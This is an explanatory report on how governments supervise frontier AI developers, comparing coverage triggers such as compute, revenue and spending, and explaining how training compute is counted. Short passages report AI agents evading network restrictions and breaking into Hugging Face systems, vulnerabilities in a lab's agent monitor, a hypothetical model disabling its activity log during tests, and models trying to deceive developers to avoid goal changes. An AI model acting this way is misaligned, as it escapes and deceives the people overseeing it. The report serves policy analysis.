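# Supervising frontier AI developers: advance engagement, thresholds and verification

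## What supervision of AI developers means

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. One model can draft a contract, look for flaws in software and advise on a laboratory procedure, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will use it for. Several governments now oversee these developers directly. Officials deal with a developer before it releases a model, and legal duties begin once a developer or a model passes a set size or level of ability.

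A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and each law sets its own test for which models count. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. That definition is awkward to write into a statute because nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists, so lawmakers have relied on quantities they can count, usually training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A threshold is the level of compute, money or capability at which a duty begins, and a capability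 threshold depends on what a model can do in tests.

### From training run to release

A developer starts work on a new model by gathering and cleaning text, code, images and other material, and by securing computing capacity for the main training run. By then its engineers have planned the size of the run, so an official who asked could learn roughly how much compute the model will take, though not what it will be able to do. An official with the legal power could also attach conditions before the run starts.

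The main run, or pre-training, lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The developer saves copies of the model along the way and can test them. In post-training, staff then train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalize bad ones, and keep testing until they are satisfied with the results. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from letting models use more computation while they answer, so a test of an early copy can understate what the finished model can do. Finally, the developer adds filters, tools and an interface, and releases the product. The developer can still change the model or switch it off if customers reach it through servers the developer controls. But if the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order to withdraw the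 model won't remove the copies people already have.

Outside evaluators have mostly come in near the end of development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how they typically test a nearly finished copy of the model through an external interface, which tells them little about how the company itself uses the model. Yet developers use new models internally to write code and run experiments before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), this internal use doesn't produce the signals that regulators and competitors can pick up from a public release, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist or what they can do.

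Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An official who looked only at models about to be released could easily have missed this activity.

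Deeper access is possible. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

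### Supervision, and how it works in banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills defines supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials can gather non-public information from a company without first opening an investigation, by reading its internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They also have discretion over how to respond, from giving private advice to demanding changes or delaying a product. Officials need both powers to make informed decisions and act on them.

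Supervision of this kind developed in banking, and the daily work of bank supervisors explains it better than the definition does. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank (the Fed), supervises firms. In 2014 it assigned a standing team of between eight and 21 people, with an average of 12, to each of the largest firms it supervised. Specialists in credit, liquidity and other risks joined from elsewhere in the New York Fed. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts met the chief financial officer, and other members met the heads of the main businesses.

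The teams spent much of their time reading and talking. They could request any report a bank produced, and they routinely received so many daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that they read mainly for what had changed. They were especially interested in board papers, which showed what information the decision makers had been given. In meetings, a supervisor might ask an executive how he had become comfortable with a decision, then ask a colleague the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. If something looked wrong, the team investigated further, through extra meetings and data requests or through a formal examination with advance notice, written findings and a final report. The bank remained responsible for managing its own risks throughout, and the supervisors wanted to know whether it had sound processes for doing so.

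Bank supervisors can start by giving feedback in conversation. When they find a significant deficiency, they write to the bank's board. The mildest letter, a "matter requiring attention", sets a time frame for fixing the problem, and a more urgent version requires immediate action. The next step is a confidential agreement, which often restricts what the bank may do in the meantime. Supervisors can then issue formal orders and fines, most of which are public. They can skip steps if the problem is serious enough. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 of the mildest letters, 160 urgent ones, 20 confidential agreements and 20 formal actions. The matters requiring attention that banks resolved by the end of that period took an average of 1.4 years to resolve.

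Eisenbach and colleagues describe this system but do not assess whether it works. An agency with discretion can also relax its supervision as readily as tighten it, and the Fed has since relaxed its own. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the Fed's May 2026 guidance encourages examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and leave aside processes and paperwork that pose no such risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes a review, begun in February 2026, in which staff close or downgrade older findings that do not meet the new standard.

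### One concern under four kinds of regulation

Suppose that three weeks before a planned release, a developer's own tests show that its new model switched off the activity log on the computer where it was working in two of 400 runs. Nobody has been harmed, the engineers suspect a bug in the test, and no law mentions logs.

Under fixed rules, the developer has to do what the statute requires. It might have to run certain named tests and publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The developer has done both, so it can release on schedule. An agency could write a new rule about logs, but probably not within three weeks. If lawmakers had foreseen the problem and banned the release of any model that disables a log in testing, the developer and a court would both know whether the release was legal, but the ban would also block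 a model even if the only fault was in the test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) discusses requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Someone then has to judge what is acceptable, so the paper calls for regulators and third parties to oversee compliance closely, which amounts to supervision.

Under licensing, the developer may not release the model until an official approves it. The official can consider the two odd runs, and refuse approval, if the application form asks about such things or the developer volunteers them. Every other model has to wait for approval too, even if it is harmless. ControlAI, a campaign group, would also require licenses of companies that build applications on an already licensed model, though approval would be automatic where the application adds no significant capability. Unless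 the license also covers internal use, it does nothing about the weeks before release when the developer's own staff are already using the model.

Liability applies only after harm occurs. If the missing log later hides a break-in at a customer's company, the customer can sue, and a court will decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to investigate now, without the government having to employ experts. But the customer would have to prove what the model did, even though the model had switched off the log. Damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed what the company can pay. Wills says only that traditional liability might deal poorly with risks to society at large, such as the use of a model in developing weapons.

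A supervisor with a standing team would have a fair chance of seeing the two runs in that week's test reports. She would ask the engineer and the head of safety separately what happened, suggest fixing the suspected bug and rerunning the test, and find out from the teams at other developers whether they had seen anything similar. If the model did not disable the log in the second test, the release would go ahead and she would simply record the episode. If the model still disabled the log and the company wanted to release it anyway, she could put her demand in writing, with a date, and then hold up the release. The drawbacks are that the company could not know beforehand what would satisfy her, a different supervisor might allow the release, and the public might never hear of the episode.

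Actual regulatory regimes combine these tools. Banks, for example, need charters, must obey capital rules, can be taken to court and have supervisors. The open question for AI is whether licensing, rules and liability are enough without supervision.

### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Supervision gives officials real power, sometimes with little accountability, so Wills does not recommend it for industry in general. In the longer article behind his argument, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he reserves it for cases where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

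The case for supervision consists mostly of arguments that the alternatives are inadequate. Developers know far more than officials about their own models, so officials would struggle to write detailed rules, and the rules would soon be out of date because the technology moves fast. Many of the most serious risks are also still speculative. A legislature that regulates heavily today may give up useful innovation to prevent harms that would never have happened, while one that waits may first learn of a danger from an accident. Supervision lets governments hold off on rigid rules while officials build expertise and watch for early warnings. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety as fields where governments already supervise industries that know more than they do.

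An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on this and adds a practical test, arguing that close supervision is expensive and so makes sense only where accidents are very harmful and there are few firms. According to Federal Reserve figures for the end of 2025, the Fed's most demanding program covers eight banks out of the roughly 3,600 institutions it supervises. The essay estimates that three to six US companies are at the AI frontier. It also concedes that the existence of such regimes in banking and nuclear power does not prove that governments had good reasons for them, since politics and history may explain them instead.

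The harder problem with the analogy is that banking and nuclear regulators have widely agreed measures of risk, while AI has no agreed way to tell how safe a model is. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that this favors flexible oversight over fixed rules. That seems right, but the lack of agreed measures also gives a supervisor less basis for challenging a company that insists its model is safe. The Fed can tell its examiners to focus on material risk rather than process because it has some idea how to recognize material risk in a bank. For now, an AI supervisor would have to rely heavily on checking a company's processes.

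Wills would have a statute prohibit certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a threshold amount of compute, unless the developer submits to supervision. This resembles licensing, but the developer enters a continuing relationship with officials before the model exists, early enough for them to follow its internal use. The compute threshold only determines which developers come under supervision. It can be a rough guide to danger because officials examine the danger itself afterwards.

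Supervised developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could request more information, review documents and observe meetings. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes Wills's list of possible powers, which extends to undoing a deployment, though this would achieve little if people had already downloaded an open-weight model. Wills mainly worries that supervisors will come to serve the industry, that their remit will expand, that thieves will target the information they hold, and that they will use their discretion arbitrarily.

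### Who oversees developers in December 2026

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers. Some states have also passed binding laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. There is also a Code of Practice, and Charnock and colleagues note that its signatories commit to evaluation by independent outsiders. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests models by agreement, and no statute requires developers to take part.

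## Choosing which developers are covered

A law for frontier developers needs a test that identifies them and that companies can apply to themselves, and so does Wills's scheme for supervision. If the test is too broad, officials spend scarce time on companies whose models pose little danger, and those companies pay for needless lawyers and paperwork. If it is too narrow, a company may develop a dangerous model without having to tell the government it exists.

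A covered developer is a company that a given law or proposal applies to. Lawmakers can choose from five main triggers: training compute, revenue, research spending, measured capability, and designation by an official. Most laws combine two of them.

### What each trigger gets right and wrong

Coverage has usually depended on training compute, mainly because a developer can tell months ahead whether a planned run will cross the threshold, and nobody has to decide first whether the model is dangerous.

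California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would originally have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics objected that this threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators added a second condition, that the compute cost at least $100 million. On chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million and the model is covered. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs about $70 million and the model is no longer covered.

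Compute thresholds showed a different weakness within weeks of the veto, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute was almost certainly below the SB 1047 threshold. Such models also do better when they have longer to reason, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computation. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, criticizes compute thresholds as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight of performance. That approach is appealing, but it requires someone to measure performance.

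Revenue is much easier to check, since it appears in a company's accounts and an auditor can confirm it without knowing anything about AI. A revenue threshold also spares startups, which is why a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opposition. Even at $100 million, only two developers were known at the time to meet both the compute and revenue conditions, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer written while the bill was pending.

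But revenue measures what a company sold last year, which may have little to do with what it is building. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train the world's most capable model before selling anything, while a supermarket chain could meet a $500 million revenue threshold without having any AI models. Anthropic's (2026) framework for US lawmakers would count only revenue from AI. AI revenue is more relevant than total revenue but harder to calculate for a company that bundles AI into its search engine or office software.

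A threshold based on AI research spending is more closely tied to the activity that worries lawmakers, and it covers laboratories that have investors but no customers. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, like this test because it exempts small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to substantial research investment lets smaller innovators keep building new technologies. Deciding which spending counts is difficult. The bill includes money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Spending on safety tests and security therefore brings a company closer to the threshold, although at $1 billion or more this probably has little effect on companies' behavior. A spending test also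 fails to cover a developer that gets a capable model cheaply, for instance by improving an open-weight model that another company paid to train.

A capability threshold avoids these proxies, but someone has to test the model first, which is a serious problem.

The last option is to let an official designate a model or company as covered. The European Union's AI Act does this as a backstop. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", mainly models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's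 size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

Designation can cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold, provided officials learn of it. But a company cannot calculate in advance whether it will be designated, and an official might designate a company for political reasons. US legislators have been wary of this power. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power and required a state department to send them annual recommendations instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Neither the California law nor the federal bill lets an official extend coverage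 to a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

### What the laws and proposals use

Three US states have adopted almost the same test for which developers to cover: California in SB 53 (2025), New York in the RAISE Act as amended by a New York State Senate (2026) bill, and Illinois in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three sets of thresholds materially identical.

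South Korea has applied a compute test since January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, summarizes the test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a blueprint for a US federal law.

| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Test for the model | Test for the company |
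|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others under Annex XIII | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations | For the fuller duties, more than $500 million in gross revenue last calendar year, including affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations, in a model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
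| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force, with most fines deferred during 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | None for the safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
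| ARI blueprint | Proposal | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year |
| Anthropic framework | Proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version of New York's law combined 10²⁶ operations with $100 million in compute costs, much like SB 1047. The amendment adopted California's revenue figure, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as a narrower group of large developers. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, even if they train a very large model.

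In South Korea, compute is only one part of the test. The draft of the detailed rules described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ and left further criteria to the science minister. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the technical thresholds are expected to cover only a very limited set of models. Under separate thresholds, a foreign company must appoint a local representative if it averages at least one million daily users in Korea or earns at least about $6.6 million a year from AI services. A company with many users and a small model may therefore need a representative in Korea without having any of the safety duties that apply to large models.

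Small differences in wording change which developers the federal proposals would cover. The FRONTIER Act joins its revenue and spending tests with "and", so a laboratory that spent $8 billion on AI over three years but took in $40 million would fall outside even the lower tier, whatever it had built. Anthropic's proposal joins them with "or", which closes this gap, and ARI's does not count revenue. Anthropic can also set its compute threshold ten times lower than the American statutes do because it relies mainly on its financial test to narrow coverage. The company has an obvious interest in where these thresholds fall. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress.

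A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, applies a revenue condition even to ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws apply that first tier to companies of any size, so they would cover a small company that trained a very large model.

### The argument for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a developer's spending instead of on any feature of its models. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are working at the frontier.

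Their main reason is that some serious dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such things. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One might be a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge but lacks the skill. Both could escape regulation under a law that applies a threshold to each model separately.

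They also think a company is easier to define than a model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and add new tools, so a duty that applies to each "new model" forces lawmakers to say how much change makes a model new. If the duty applies to the company, the company can report every few months on any major new capability it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running. The companies at the frontier and their budgets also change more slowly than the technology, so officials would not have to revise the trigger as often.

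Existing regulation offers some support for regulating the firm rather than each product. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, and a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring for new attacks.

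A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already prevent this in banking and labor law by treating companies under common control as one, and the three state laws do the same when they add up revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any attempt to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The argument is more persuasive about what a law should require than about what should trigger it. A statute can use a model to determine which companies it covers, then regulate everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, though they think it keeps some of the faults of a compute threshold. SB 53, which California enacted two months after their paper came out, partly takes this approach. It uses a 10²⁶ compute threshold to determine which developers it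 covers, and requires the large ones to explain how they protect unreleased weights, govern themselves and manage the risks of using their models internally. Lawmakers worried about stolen secrets and disloyal employees can therefore keep compute in the trigger and still impose duties that address those risks.

### What defenders of model and use rules can reply

The best defense of model-based rules is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever made it. If a small company publishes the weights of a model that can help design a weapon, people who download it can use it for that purpose regardless of the company's research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, that their approach might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models. California's legislators anticipated the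 same problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

This reply supports compute thresholds less than it first appears to. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model for $50 million, a $1 billion spending test will miss it, but so will a test of 10²⁶ FLOP if the methods work by reducing the compute needed. Among model-based rules, only one based on capability has a clear advantage over the spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would add that the leading companies will still create risks of their own, because they will be the first to encounter the behavior of the most advanced models. There would therefore still be a case for a law aimed at large developers even if small ones became dangerous.

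Some people prefer to regulate how models are used, because a model that is harmless in a translation app might do real damage when a bank uses it to refuse loans. The bank also knows far more about its customers than the developer does. A rule about lending applies to the bank regardless of the developer's size, whereas the coverage clauses in the table offer little help to someone denied a loan by a small, badly designed model.

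Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules of this kind are justified, but they warn that such rules can end up covering a great deal. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, credit and many other services. On their reading, a company might have had to write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That criticism of HB 1709 is fair because the bill was very broad, but it would not apply to a rule confined to final decisions on loans. Their stronger objection is that users can do little about dangers that arise in training. A bank, for example, has no realistic way to discover that a model has learned to deceive its developers.

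The two approaches therefore mostly address different harms. A legislature worried about unfair lending has good reason to regulate banks' use of AI, while one worried about stolen weights or models that escape control has to regulate the developer.

### Why California's experts would not rely on compute alone

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how the state should approach frontier AI. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommends that lawmakers decide what a policy is for before choosing a number. Disclosure, outside assessment and accident reporting can each have a different threshold, and training compute is a poor basis for some of them. For example, if the purpose is to learn about harm after release, the number of people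 using a model may matter more than the compute used to train it.

The experts find compute the most attractive of the measures that reflect a model's cost, but for most purposes they would combine it with others. They also doubt general tests of a developer's size, since a small or new company can produce an influential model. They differ somewhat from Ball and Ramakrishnan on this, although a test of AI spending is a better guide than a measure such as the number of employees. Because the technology changes quickly, Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure when it stops working, as well as update the threshold figure.

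SB 53, which cites the report, sets useful criteria for future definitions. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A developer can tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but usually only the developer knows the exact figure, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is simple and, for a listed company, public, but even the company may not be able to predict this year's figure. A company plans its spending, but outsiders will struggle to separate AI research from the rest of its budget. Capability is the hardest of the four to determine in advance and the least simple to test, and outsiders can verify it only if they have access to the model.

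No trigger does well on all three points, which is a good reason to combine them. The American laws and bills mostly join their conditions with "and", so each added condition exempts more companies. This protects small firms and saves officials' time, but it doesn't cover a capable model that took little compute to train. To cover such a model, lawmakers would need to join at least one condition with "or", as the EU does with its power of designation.

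### The circularity of capability triggers

If a statute covered any developer whose model can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the statute applied. But testing is one of the main things the statute would require of covered developers, so a company that didn't test its model wouldn't learn that it was required to.

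Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a law would discourage companies from looking for dangerous properties, when the public depends on those companies for much of what it knows about these dangers. A capability threshold is also a poor basis for duties that should begin before training ends, because some dangers may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to assess and may not yet be settled. Experts disagree about what some tests show. For example, models in certain experiments have tried to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but experts dispute whether models would do this in ordinary use.

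The practical solution has two steps. A simple first filter, such as compute or spending, determines which developers have to test their models. The test results then determine what else each developer must do. The filter can be fairly crude because it only has to find models worth testing.

Suppose 200 companies each train one general-purpose model in a year, three of the models are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $200 million. A filter that selects ten companies cuts the cost to $10 million, but if those ten include only two of the dangerous models, the third goes untested and officials have no sign that anything is wrong. A looser filter that selects 40 companies might find it for another $30 million. An unnecessary test of a harmless model is a small loss compared with the damage a dangerous model could do if it were wrongly excluded. It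 therefore makes sense to set a low threshold if crossing it leads only to a test, and to reserve more expensive duties for models that show worrying capabilities when tested.

Existing laws follow this pattern only in part. In the EU, the 10²⁵ line creates a presumption about capability, which the developer can contest with evidence. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model reaches them, which leaves much of the second step to the companies. The United States also has a voluntary arrangement under an executive order of June 2026. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the government asks developers for access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before broader release and has a classified benchmark for deciding which models those are.

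ARI and Anthropic both expect to need capability thresholds eventually. ARI would have the regulator adopt a workable definition with technical help from CAISI. Anthropic says only that such a threshold may make sense if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Neither specifies a test that a regulator could use now.

### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies that offer their models in both California and the EU show how much the choice of trigger matters. Alder is a large AI laboratory. Its best model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its revenue is $12 billion a year, and it spends $15 billion a year on AI research. Birch has 40 employees, $30 million in revenue and a research budget of $120 million. Its only model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but finds software flaws as well as any other model. Cedar is a retail chain with $60 billion in revenue. It spends $1.5 billion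 a year developing general-purpose assistants for staff and shoppers. The largest took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is mediocre at everything.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the large laboratory | Covered by presumption | Covered, with the fuller duties | Covered |
| Birch, the small laboratory with a very capable model | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |
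| Cedar, the rich company with modest models | Not covered by presumption, and its abilities give little reason to designate it | Not covered | Covered |

All three rules catch Alder, as would every other rule in the earlier table. Cedar has 120 times the revenue that California requires of a large developer, but this has no effect because none of its models passes 10²⁶ FLOP. If it trained a single experimental model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the fuller duties would apply at once, because its revenue from groceries already exceeds the threshold. The spending clause covers Cedar already. Ball and Ramakrishnan could defend this by arguing that a company with such a budget might well train a frontier model next year, and lawmakers could choose a higher figure. For now, though, an official who could visit only Cedar or Birch would do better to visit Birch.

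Under SB 53, Birch does not have even the basic duties of a frontier developer. Changing the revenue threshold would not help, because Birch is below the compute threshold. The EU can cover Birch, but only after someone notices what its model can do. An outside researcher might publish a striking test result, and the scientific panel might then alert the Commission, which would still have to study the model and decide. Birch might already have published the weights by then.

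Lowering the compute threshold to 7 × 10²⁴ would automatically cover Birch, but also Cedar and probably many other companies with unremarkable models. No compute threshold can include Birch and leave out Cedar, because Cedar's weaker model took more compute to train. Somebody has to test the models to tell them apart.

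## Counting training compute and revising the threshold

Birch's model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Cedar's took 9 × 10²⁴, so both are just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Those figures depend on what the two companies chose to count. If Birch left out the compute it spent generating practice material for its model, the total might be over the threshold. A law with a compute threshold therefore needs rules for counting compute, and someone has to revise the threshold as the technology changes.

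### Two ways to work out the figure

Engineers usually estimate training compute from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Training then takes about twice that much work to calculate how each parameter should change. That comes to about six operations per parameter per token, or

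C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for any one token has an N of 50 billion, and anyone who put the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute twentyfold.

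For a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method calculates training compute from hardware use. In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lets them multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the share of that peak they achieved. The guidelines list the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, an H100 completes about 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations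 a second.

Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to know. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip, 34% utilization gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. The 50% that the Commission assumes in its examples gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵. Both results are above the EU threshold, but someone who knew the chips and the dates could still overestimate the compute by almost half by assuming the wrong utilization.

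Pre-training is only part of the total. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spends a further 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds the American threshold too. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) along with the original training run.

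A narrow count could reverse that result. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its attempts, using about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, using about six. If it trains on everything it writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that left out the writing step would report a total of about 8.9 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold. The wording of SB 53 favors the larger figure because it covers computing for reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't directly address the computing used to write attempts.

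### What counts toward the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. Counted that way, the example model's training compute would stay at 3.6 × 10²⁵ no matter how much reinforcement learning followed.

As a general rule, the European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a shorter set of rules. The Forum accepts both methods of calculation, though it considers the formula more precise and often preferable.

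| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Discarded work | Leave out experiments that only taught the staff something | Leave out discarded versions and branches |
| Private synthetic data | Count the compute used to generate it, including rejected samples | No rule |
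| Training a teacher model | Leave out | No rule |
| Safety tests | Leave out | No rule |
| Tolerance | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

The two sets of rules mostly agree where they overlap. The important differences are in the items the Forum doesn't cover, which have become a large part of how developers build models. These include synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written, and distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

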